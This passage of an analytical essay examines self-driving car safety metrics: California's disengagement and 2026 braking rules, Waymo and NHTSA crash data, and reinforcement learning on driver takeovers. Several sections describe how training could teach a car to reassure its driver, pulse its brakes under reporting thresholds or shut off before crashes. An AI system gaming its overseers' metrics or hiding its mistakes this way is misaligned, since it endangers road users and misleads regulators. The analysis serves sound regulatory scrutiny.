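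That defence is a good reason to collect the reports but a weak reason to rank companies by them. If a company omits a hundred events, its description of a car that failed to see a bus is still useful, but its disengagement rate is not. The DMV at least partly agreed, saying in its 2026 release that it never designed the reports for comparing companies. People compared companies anyway, which a regulator should probably expect when it publishes the two figures needed to calculate a rate. The defence also grew weaker after federal crash reporting began in 2021.

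### Takeovers as a reward

No company is known to have trained its software with its California disengagement count as the objective. But researchers have trained cars on a very similar measure, and their methods show what optimization would do to such a metric.

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Alex Kendall and colleagues at Wayve, a British start-up, used reinforcement learning to teach a real car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, which took under 20 minutes of driving. The software used images from a single camera to control the steering and speed. Each attempt lasted until the safety driver took over. The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, which adds up to distance over time, so the software was in effect trained to travel as far as possible before a takeover. Kendall and colleagues measured the results in metres per disengagement, so the training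 objective and the test were nearly the same quantity.

Later methods penalize the takeover itself. *RLIF* (2023), by Jianlan Luo and colleagues, gives a robot a reward of −1 when a person steps in and 0 the rest of the time, with no other description of the task. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), Quanyi Li, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou trained driving software in a simulator with a person ready to take the controls. The software receives a penalty at the moment of takeover, which is larger the more the person's action differs from the one the software had chosen.

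Driver takeovers are attractive as a training signal because a competent driver recognizes and reacts to much of what makes driving bad, even though nobody can write all of it down. But a takeover depends on both what the car does and whether the driver objects, so training can reduce takeovers by changing either one.

Suppose a car gets into ten dangerous situations every 1,000 miles. The driver takes over in eight of them and twice when nothing is wrong, for a total of ten takeovers, or one every 100 miles. If training halves the number of dangerous situations and the driver behaves as before, there will be six takeovers, or one every 167 miles. If training instead makes the car move so smoothly that the driver notices only three of the ten dangerous situations and has only one false alarm, there will be four takeovers, or one every 250 miles. The smoother car earns the higher reward, but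 it has seven dangerous situations per 1,000 miles in which the driver doesn't step in, compared with one for the safer car and two for the original.

This can happen even if the software has no model of the driver. A car that drifts slowly out of its lane may alarm a driver less than one that makes small, sudden movements, and training reinforces whatever behavior tends to come before long stretches without a takeover.

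Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed the underlying problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which matters more and earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. If a fetching trip is worth 10 and a spell of sorting is worth 6, but half of the trips are interrupted and earn nothing, a trip is worth only 5 on average and the robot learns to stay inside. The interruptions were meant to protect the robot, but they unintentionally changed what it learned about the task.

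Their remedy is a learning rule under which the robot behaves as if no one will interrupt it again. Some standard methods nearly have this property already. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the best available action follows it, even if a different one did, so under suitable conditions interruptions don't bias what it learns in the long run. A related method, Sarsa, has to be modified because it learns from the action actually taken next.

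The remedy can't help a system that learns from takeovers. It keeps interruptions from affecting the robot's estimate of what its actions are worth, whereas Wayve's reward and the later penalties depend on takeovers affecting that estimate. A system learns from a takeover only if the takeover lowers its reward, and training will then favour any available way of avoiding takeovers, including ways the engineers don't want. Engineers can make those ways harder to find, but they can't remove the incentive without also removing the signal the system learns from.

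None of these experiments reported a car that had learned to reassure its driver, but they also gave that behaviour little chance to appear. Wayve's car spent minutes on one short road, with no choice of route and a driver who was paying close attention. Kendall and colleagues foresaw that their reward might teach a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns across oncoming traffic in Britain, but the car had no opportunity to do so on that road. Li, Peng and Zhou tested their finished software on new simulated roads with nobody ready to take over and counted its crashes, so their evidence of better driving didn't depend on anyone's vigilance. The theory in *RLIF* assumes that people are more likely to step in when the robot's choice is clearly worse than the alternative. That is reasonable at the start of training, but a reassuring car would break that assumption. Orseau and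 Armstrong's results are mathematical and involve no drivers. The argument that training on takeovers can teach a car to hide its mistakes is sound, but it is still unknown how often this would happen and after how much training.

### Why the DMV dropped the count

In April 2025 the California DMV still planned to expand disengagement reporting. It proposed monthly reports with standardized categories, covering nearly every takeover, because it said the reports pointed to conditions that were difficult for the cars. The DMV described the industry as "collectively opposed". That December it issued a revised draft, accompanied by a *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, that proposed replacing the reports instead. The final rules of 28 April 2026 removed them.

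The DMV's stated reason is that it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety performance. Companies had argued that disengagements overlap with system failures and driverless cars stranded in traffic, and are the least connected to safety of the three, because test drivers so often take over by choice or as routine. The DMV accepted this argument. It wanted data on how well the system worked, without "operational decisions or conservative safety practices" mixed in, and it wanted to spare companies from reporting many harmless events.

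The reasoning is persuasive on the point that matters most for training, which is that counting cautious takeovers penalizes caution. But it came from the companies that had to file the reports, and it was about whether the counts were relevant. The DMV did not give gaming as a reason for the repeal. The new rules also cover stranded cars and hard braking. They count a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, so someone at the company still has to decide afterwards why the driver took over.

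## Setting definitions and thresholds: California's 2026 reporting rules

Companies that test self-driving cars in California now report hard braking, stranded cars, system failures and miles driven instead of disengagements. A car's computer can measure braking and mileage, and learned software can exploit the precise definitions of these metrics. Someone at the company has to judge whether a stop or a fault meets its vaguer definition, so people can exploit the vagueness when they decide what to report.

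### What companies now report

The definitions below come from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and, for commercial service, its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Count | What a company reports | During testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking events | Automated braking above 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, on a public road with a posted limit of 35 mph or more | Monthly | No regular reports |
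| Vehicle immobilizations | A driverless car that stops in an active travel lane and can't continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Malfunctions that lead a test driver (or, in commercial service, the person in the driver's seat) to take over | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Miles | Miles each car drove in automated mode | Monthly | Quarterly |

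The monthly reports start 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on 28 April 2026, the day the state approved them, the reports start in late August.

A braking event has to meet every condition in the table. A rate of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity, which passengers would feel as a hard stop. At that rate, a car takes 0.6 seconds to lose 3 m/s, so the half-second condition makes a difference only above 6 m/s². The 35 mph condition applies to the road's posted limit, not the car's speed, so even a slow-moving car can produce a braking event on a 40 mph avenue. Braking on a 30 mph street doesn't count, whatever the car's speed.

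For each event, the company reports the time and place, the kind of object the software perceived, the object's distance and closing speed, how much speed the vehicle lost, and the highest braking rate averaged over half a second. The California DMV had also planned to require companies that wanted to expand driverless testing to explain the cause of each event and what they had done about it. It dropped the requirement because it would have meant reviewing the events by hand.

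The definition of immobilization excludes a car that stops and later drives on by itself, but it is less clear about a car that gets remote help. The rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers and brakes the car from elsewhere, from a remote assistant, who only gives it information or a new instruction. If an assistant's instruction gets the car moving, nobody has driven or retrieved it, so the stop seems not to count. But the permitted answers to how the car left the lane include "moved by command issued by the remote assistant", so a company could reasonably read the rule either way.

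A system failure is a malfunction that keeps the software from driving reliably "on a sustained basis", and the definition also covers "degraded or inhibited" driving. The causes a company can select include weather and the actions of other road users. Neither is a malfunction, so the DMV presumably expects companies to report more than broken parts.

The section on braking requires companies to report braking events but sets no limit on their number and no penalty for each one. But an application to start commercial service must include every braking event from the previous 12 months, and the California DMV doesn't say how many would count against the applicant. A company that doesn't know what number is acceptable has some reason to keep lowering its count. Publicity could add to the pressure, since the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize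 Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents hard braking, immobilizations and system failures as "new safety metrics".

### How a braking penalty could affect training

This example uses California's thresholds, but the scene and the rewards are invented. A car is travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the speed limit, when it detects an obstacle 20 metres ahead. A car that brakes steadily at rate *a* from speed *v* stops in v²/2a. At 7.5 m/s² it stops in about 16 metres, short of the obstacle, and the company has to report a braking event. At 4.9 m/s² it would need 25 metres, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 16 mph. The company would probably have to report the crash, but it would have no braking event to report.

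Steady braking can't avoid both the crash and the report, because stopping within 20 metres takes at least 6.1 m/s². The car could have avoided both by detecting the obstacle earlier or driving more slowly. Detecting it a third of a second earlier would have given the car 25 metres, enough to stop at 4.9 m/s². At 30 mph, it could have stopped at that rate in about 18 metres. A penalty on braking events might teach either behaviour, which would be a real improvement. Whether it does depends on which behaviour is easiest to learn in training and on what else the reward contains.

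Suppose the company adds a crash penalty to the simple driving reward introduced earlier:

R = d − λh − κc

where *h* now counts braking events and *c* is the number of crashes. If λ is 2, the hard stop costs 2 and the soft-braking crash costs κ. If the company forgot to charge for crashes, training would favour hitting the obstacle. Any κ above 2 reverses that. No sensible company would set it lower, so this crude version of the problem is easy to remove.

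The problem is harder to remove when a crash is possible but not certain. Suppose the obstacle is a cyclist who will probably clear the lane in time, and that braking softly leads to a crash with probability *p*. Soft braking then carries an average penalty of pκ, and training favours it whenever *p* is below λ/κ. If κ is 1,000, the software will brake softly to avoid a braking event at crash risks of up to 1 in 500. To make it brake hard for a risk as small as *p*, the company needs a crash penalty above λ/p. For a risk of one in a million, that is 2 million, or a million times the penalty for a hard stop.

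Hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, so gentle braking is sometimes the right response to a very small risk. But unless λ happens to match the danger of such a crash, the penalty influences the choice between hard and gentle braking for a reason unrelated to safety.

Raising the crash penalty κ makes the soft-braking crash less attractive, but it doesn't prevent a subtler kind of gaming, in which the car pulses its brakes. Suppose the car brakes at 7.5 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, eases off to 4.9 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, and repeats. It stops in just over 17 metres without ever exceeding 5 m/s² for half a second at a stretch. Real brakes change force more gradually, so the stop would take somewhat longer, but the car has almost 3 metres to spare. Under the reward above, this pulsed stop incurs no penalty, while the steady hard stop incurs a penalty of 2, whatever the value of κ.

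Pulsed braking wouldn't hurt anyone in this scene, but it would hide that the car detected the obstacle late. It avoids a reportable event only if the half second must be unbroken, which is the natural reading of the rule. If the DMV averaged the rate over half a second, this stop would average about 7 m/s² and would count as an event. The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) uses such an average for the highest braking rate, but it doesn't explain how to time the half second that determines whether an event occurred.

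The Alliance for Automotive Innovation raised a concern with the California DMV that counting takeovers makes test drivers hesitate. The same concern applies to counting hard stops.

### San Francisco's objections

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) commented on a revised draft of the rules on 18 December 2025, after consulting the city's police and fire departments. It supported braking reports as an early sign of crash risk, though it noted that a braking event "can illustrate either excellent driving or unduly risky driving" (SFMTA, 2025). It objected to where the reports would apply and to several terms that companies would interpret for themselves.

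The SFMTA objected most clearly to the 35 mph condition. San Francisco has had more automated driving than anywhere else in California, but almost none of its roads apart from freeways have limits that high, so the city expected hardly any braking reports from its streets. Cars also share those streets with pedestrians and cyclists, who face up to a 25 percent risk of death when hit at speeds below 35 mph. The agency noted that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests pedestrian crash prevention at 12 and 25 mph. It asked the DMV to cover, at a minimum, any braking linked to a possible encounter with someone outside a vehicle.

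The final rule kept the 35 mph condition without that exception. The California DMV reasoned that faster roads are "where the risk of collision from unexpected braking is greater". It also wanted to avoid collecting reports of many harmless manoeuvres, which could mislead the public about how safe the cars are.

The DMV and the city seem to have been worried about different dangers. Needless braking can get a car hit from behind, and the California State Assembly cites research that found rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. It also cites a federal investigation of Cruise over inappropriate hard braking, which ended in 2024 after a software recall. If needless braking is the main concern, looking at faster roads makes sense. The city was more worried about cars that brake late for people, which happens on slow streets too.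 A company could lower the count by making its cars brake more gently everywhere, which might reduce rear-end crashes but would make late stops for pedestrians more dangerous.

The details in each report could help the DMV tell these cases apart. An entry of "no recognized object" suggests needless braking. For a stationary obstacle, the deceleration the car needed equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the distance. In the example this is 6.1 m/s², so the hard stop was necessary, and the DMV could ask why the car detected the obstacle so late. But the DMV would have no braking record to examine for the car that brakes at 4.9 m/s².

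San Francisco also wanted companies to break down their mileage by county and large city. The adopted rule requires only a total for each car, divided between testing with and without a driver. A company can therefore lower any braking rate by adding miles on slower streets. Suppose it drives 10,000 miles on roads with limits of 35 mph or more and has 20 braking events, or 2 per 1,000 miles. If it adds 30,000 miles on slower streets, where no event can count, its rate falls to 0.5 with the same software. As with the old disengagement reports, outsiders couldn't correct the figure, because companies don't have to report where the miles were driven.

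The SFMTA asked who decides whether a travel lane is "active" under the definition of an immobilization. A company might decide that the apron of a fire station isn't active when no engine is coming or going. The agency wanted the word deleted, but the final definition keeps it. The California DMV says it expanded the details companies must give about immobilizations in line with comments asking for "clear safety relevance and objective criteria". "Active" is not very objective, although a plain reading would probably settle most cases.

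The city's more serious objection is about cars that stop in traffic and call for remote help. The draft set no time after which such a stop would count. The SFMTA warned that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes without the company ever considering it unable to continue. The final rule sets no such time either. If someone drives the car away, the company has to report how many minutes it stood there, but if the car resumes by itself, the company may have nothing to report.

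In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The California State Assembly cites this as an example of immobilization, but adds that the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot. Any car that started again without a human driver would probably fall outside the definition, so an incident that lawmakers use to explain the metric might produce few reports.

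The adopted text addresses one of the city's concerns. The SFMTA wanted the definition to include cars that have to be towed, and the definition now covers any car that "must be retrieved", with "towed away" among the permitted answers.

The city's last major objection was to the term "system failure", which the SFMTA called "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than "disengagement". The California DMV kept the term, saying that it wanted to stop counting cautious takeovers and that the term matches the standard vocabulary of SAE International, an engineering association. The DMV also expected standard reporting forms to make the data more consistent.

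Companies can still interpret a standard term differently. Suppose a test driver takes over because the car is approaching a double-parked truck without slowing down. One company may conclude that the software failed to recognize the truck and report a failure, while another may conclude that the software was working normally and would have braked a second later, so the driver was merely cautious. The rule requires companies to report every failure, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened next, but it doesn't clearly stop them from using a simulation to decide whether there was a failure.

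### Precise thresholds and vague terms

Software can control braking precisely enough to aim for 4.9 m/s² and stay just under a 5 m/s² threshold, which people can't do. A threshold that would have little effect on human drivers can thus become a target for a learned system. This could show up as an unusual number of stops just below 5 m/s². The DMV couldn't see that pattern in the braking reports, because companies report only the stops that qualify.

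Moving the threshold wouldn't remove the conflict between the count and a safe stop. From 35 mph, a car needs about 41 metres to stop at 3 m/s², 24 metres at 5 m/s² and 17 metres at 7 m/s². A threshold of 3 m/s² would record more late reactions, but also more ordinary driving. It would also create more situations in which a car could improve its count by braking too gently. A threshold of 7 m/s² would create fewer such situations, but the DMV would miss many of the late reactions it presumably wants to know about.

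Extra conditions create a similar problem. The half second, the loss of speed and the posted limit all help exclude harmless braking, but a stop that misses just one condition goes unreported. Each condition therefore adds another way for training to lower the count.

Excluding a category of driving is riskier when companies choose how much of it to do. Companies file no regular braking reports for commercial service, even though Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All companies together drove only about 9 million test miles in the last year of disengagement reports. The DMV will therefore learn much more about braking in prototypes than in the cars that carry the public.

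Training cars to lower the count of stranded vehicles can also teach them not to stop when they should. A company could lower the count legitimately by teaching its cars to pull over or to handle more situations without help. But it could also do so by letting them keep moving when they are unsure what is around them. In October 2023, a Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet. There is no suggestion that a metric caused this, but it shows the danger of moving when a car should stay put. The count can also rise through no fault of the software, as when activists disabled cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

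Vague terms are harder to train on, because training needs a score that a computer can calculate many times. A company that wanted fewer system failures would first have to define "failure" in a measurable way, perhaps by using its engineers' past decisions about which takeovers to report. The software would then learn to avoid whatever those engineers had called a failure. If they had rarely reported takeovers for late braking, training would do little to make the software brake earlier.

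The California DMV has less power over this kind of leniency than over false data. It can suspend a commercial permit if a company submits "incorrect or misleading information", but a company that sincerely reads "system failure" narrowly may have submitted nothing false, even if another company with identical cars would report twice as many failures.

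## Using crash rates as the standard

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by *exposure*, the amount of driving during which they occurred, usually measured in miles. Crashes are much closer to the harm the public wants reduced than disengagements or hard braking are. A company can lower its hard-braking count with software that brakes too softly, but it will struggle to lower its count of injured pedestrians for long unless its cars hit fewer people.

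An outcome measure also captures causes nobody predicted. An injury count, for example, rises whether the cause was late detection, a dirty sensor or an outdated map. Serious crashes are hard to hide because police, hospitals and insurers keep their own records. In the equation M = U + E, the error E is smaller and the company controls less of it.

These advantages are greatest for the most serious crashes, which are also the rarest. Minor crashes happen often enough to give a stable rate, but that rate depends heavily on what counts as a crash.

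### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Waymo publishes by far the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed. Three months earlier, it had reported a 94 percent reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death, based on just over 220 million miles (Quartz, 2026).

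To build the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for the estimated 32 percent that nobody reports to the police. That allowance raises the human rate by almost half, but without it Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

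The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal crash records for highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads, cars under manual control and events that weren't crashes, they had 736 incidents. They read the description of each one and judged 78 percent too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

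That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same areas, again excluding freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The judgements about what people would report are subjective, but the result doesn't depend on an assumption about how many human crashes go unreported, and it still supports Waymo's main conclusion. The study isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions.

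The two sources disagree much more about San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes, compared with 76 percent fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the smaller reduction, and the study's figures support this. Injury crashes made up 53 percent of recorded human crashes in San Francisco but 29 percent in Phoenix, as one would expect if San Francisco's police recorded fewer minor crashes. Such underreporting would make human drivers there look safer than they are.

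The human benchmarks for injury crashes also differ. The third column below excludes Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes to make it comparable with the fourth. All figures are crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Without the allowance | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
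| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The benchmarks nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco one is more than three times the other. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is better for judging the software if the weighting is right. But if a regulator wrote "safer than local human drivers" into a permit without specifying the benchmark, a company could choose between these figures.

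Beating human drivers is also a modest test. Teoh and colleagues point out that it doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. If such drivers covered a tenth of all miles but had half of the injury crashes, everyone else would have a crash rate 44 percent below the average, and Waymo's 82 percent advantage would shrink to 68 percent against them. Nobody can do this calculation with real data, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while drunk or distracted.

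### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is

P(no crashes) = e^(−rn)

If a company averages r crashes of a given type per mile, its chance of having none in n miles falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. For a company that has had none in n miles, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is therefore about 3/n. If its rate were higher, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance would have been more than 95 percent.

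The table shows how many miles a company must drive without an event before that bound falls to the human rate. The first three rates are Waymo's benchmarks. The last comes from Teoh and colleagues, who counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no events |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
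| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. The upper bound on the fatal crash rate is still 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 2.2. Human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

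The national fatality rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles. It counts people killed, not vehicles involved, and includes freeways, so it isn't directly comparable with the last row of the table. At a rate of 1.1, a company would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse than the country as a whole. With one death it would need about 430 million miles, and with two about 570 million. Waymo has driven about 270 million miles, but the California State Assembly counts two deaths in the crashes that self-driving companies have reported since 2021. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a separate finding on deaths, and groups them with serious injuries.

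A small operator drives too few miles to prove much about its crash rate. California now requires most companies to test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a driver before testing it without one. With no crashes in that distance, the upper bound on the crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate of police-reported crashes. Even if the cars crashed five times as often as human drivers, they would have a 36 percent chance of finishing without a crash. A company can also make its rate look better by publishing after a period without crashes and waiting after a bad one. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the reporting period in advance.

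Large operators have a similar problem whenever they change their software. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in spring 2026. If a new version doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes, it would cause about one extra serious-injury crash every five months. The published rate responds slowly because it pools every version since the service began. A version that doubled the rate of all injury crashes for a month would cause about 11 extra crashes, but Waymo's reported advantage would drop only from 82 to 81 percent. A regulator could notice such a change in monthly figures, but probably not in the running total.

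### The federal crash-reporting order

Most of the US crash data on these cars exist because of an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, first issued in 2021. NHTSA issued the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in April 2025. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The order covers both automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

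A company that operates an automated driving system has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, deploys an airbag, requires a tow truck or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user outside a car. It reports other crashes monthly if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. It must also report crashes with less damage if its own car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can be fined $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

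The order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without that window, a crash would not count if the software returned control to a test driver one second before impact. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its automation shutting down, according to the California State Assembly. Small rounding errors had caused the shutdown, so nobody was evading the rule, but training could produce software that shuts down just before a crash if the reward counted only crashes in automated mode.

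A 30-second window makes that trick much harder. At 35 mph, a car covers about 470 metres in that time, so the software would have to give up control well before it could detect most hazards. But if a car stops in a lane and its automation shuts down, a crash one minute later falls outside the window.

The order's larger weakness as a source of crash rates is that companies don't have to report how far they drive. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that the counts are not adjusted for mileage. The agency wants the reports mainly to find defects, which a description of a single crash can reveal without any mileage. But among the companies running driverless cars, only Waymo publishes the mileage that researchers need, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month,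 place and type of operation.

Companies are also required to report only the crashes they know about. This matters little for robotaxis, which record almost everything, but much more for driver assistance in privately owned cars. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. A mandatory limit on reported crashes would therefore reward manufacturers for collecting less data.

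### What changes the rate without safer driving

The 2025 amendment reduced the number of crashes companies must report. Under earlier versions, they had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. Now, if another vehicle bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the company usually has nothing to report. This makes the data more comparable with police records, but a chart of reported crashes that spans June 2025 will show a drop caused by the rule change rather than by safer driving.

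Waymo's public comparison excludes some crashes that the order covers. A company has to report a crash its car contributed to even if nothing touched the car, for example when a sudden stop makes two following vehicles collide. Waymo reasonably leaves these out because police data don't include untouched vehicles as part of a crash. But if a company trained its software to reduce only the published rate, the training would not penalize the software for causing crashes in which its own car wasn't touched.

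Road mix can shift a crash rate just as it shifts a braking rate. If a fleet had injury crashes as often as Waymo's human benchmark, at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, and drove half its miles in each city, its rate would be 4.60. If it moved to 10 percent in San Francisco and 90 percent in Los Angeles, its rate would fall 37 percent, to 2.91, even though its driving hadn't changed. Waymo's location weighting would correct for this move, but not for a move from late night to midday, when crashes are less frequent, because the mileage data don't include the time of day.

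Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. Of the empty cars, 81 percent were in crashes with only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the occupied ones. A company could therefore lower its injury rate by adding empty miles. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82 percent as its injury crashes. That is good evidence that empty cars explain little of its advantage, but the extra driving may still be bad for the public, since a trip with a long empty return exposes other road users to twice the traffic.

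Counting only the crashes Waymo caused would make its record look much better. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. Counting only those 10 would cut its rate from 1.28 to 0.2 per million miles. If human drivers cause half of the crashes they are in, Waymo's reported advantage over them would grow from 68 to 90 percent. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, which leaves less room for dispute and preserves the incentive to avoid crashes that other drivers would cause.

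When a car brakes abruptly and is hit from behind, the following driver usually takes the blame, so a crash rate based on fault would not reward software for stopping smoothly. Rear-end crashes have long been a worry with self-driving cars, and they made up a high share of those cars' crashes in California's earlier reports. But a high share doesn't mean a high rate, because the share also rises when other kinds of crash become rarer. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. The second figure is based on only 13 crashes, and the data are just about consistent with no difference.

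Waymo's own figures show the same pattern. Its cars have 48 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries than human drivers do, and 96 percent fewer crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of its injury crashes. There is no sign that its cars get rear-ended more than human drivers do, but Waymo's driving has reduced these crashes the least, and a fault rule would remove most of them from the count.

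Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. When two human-driven cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet normally counts its own crashed vehicles, so Waymo argues that the crashed-vehicle rate is the right benchmark. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look 24 percent safer than human drivers when compared with the crashed-vehicle rate, but 32 percent more dangerous when compared with the crash rate.

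### Substitutes for crashes in training

A company could remove many of these problems by agreeing with its regulator on a benchmark, a definition and a reporting period. It still couldn't train its software on the resulting rate, because real crashes are too rare and learning from them would mean injuring people. Waymo's cars have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have one about every five months, whereas a training run may need millions of scored examples.

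Because crashes are rare, developers train on substitute measures that provide feedback more often. One is *time-to-collision*, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds. If a reward penalizes values below, say, 1.5 seconds, the software gets feedback from thousands of near misses instead of only from crashes.

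Substituting time-to-collision for crash rates brings back the mismatch between metric and goal that crash rates seemed to avoid. Suppose a car follows 5 metres behind a truck, both at 30 metres per second. The distance between them isn't shrinking, so the time-to-collision is infinite and the software receives no penalty. If the truck brakes hard and the car brakes equally hard 0.3 seconds later, the car needs 9 metres more than the truck to stop, and it hits the truck. A developer can add a penalty for following too closely, but that is another proxy, with its own threshold and omissions.

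Training software to avoid simulated collisions seems closer to preventing real crashes than training it to avoid the warning signs of a crash, but the result depends on how the simulated people behave. If the simulated driver behind always brakes in time, the software can stop abruptly without ever being hit. If simulated pedestrians always step back from an approaching car, the software can learn to keep going.

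Simulation also serves as evidence where real crashes are too few. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This suggests the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. The simulations can't show how many new kinds of fatal crash it might introduce, because every crash in the sample came from a human mistake.

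A company could check a substitute metric by testing whether software versions that score better on it also crash less. A large operator may have enough data to do this for minor crashes. Serious crashes are too rare for a quick check, which is also why the substitute was needed, and training may have changed how the software drives before the check is finished.

### Harm that crash rates miss

A car can endanger people for a long time without hitting anyone. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Passing a stopped school bus rarely injures anyone, because a child is rarely crossing at that moment. The law bans it every time because drivers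 can't be sure no child is crossing, but a crash rate wouldn't reflect the danger until a car hit one.

Other harms never involve a crash. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that driverless cars have driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, and that NHTSA wanted solutions by the end of July. If a patient dies because a driverless car delayed an ambulance, no crash report will record the car's role. San Francisco's transportation authority complained in 2023 that driverless cars had obstructed lanes for periods ranging from a few minutes to hours, and California's new immobilization reports cover some stops of this kind.

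These examples don't cast doubt on Waymo's injury record, because a car can be very good at avoiding collisions and still be bad at recognizing a fire scene. But if a permit depended only on crash rates, a company would have less reason to spend engineering time on fire scenes, and software that stops the car whenever its confidence is low might even lower the company's crash rate.

### How the law states the standard

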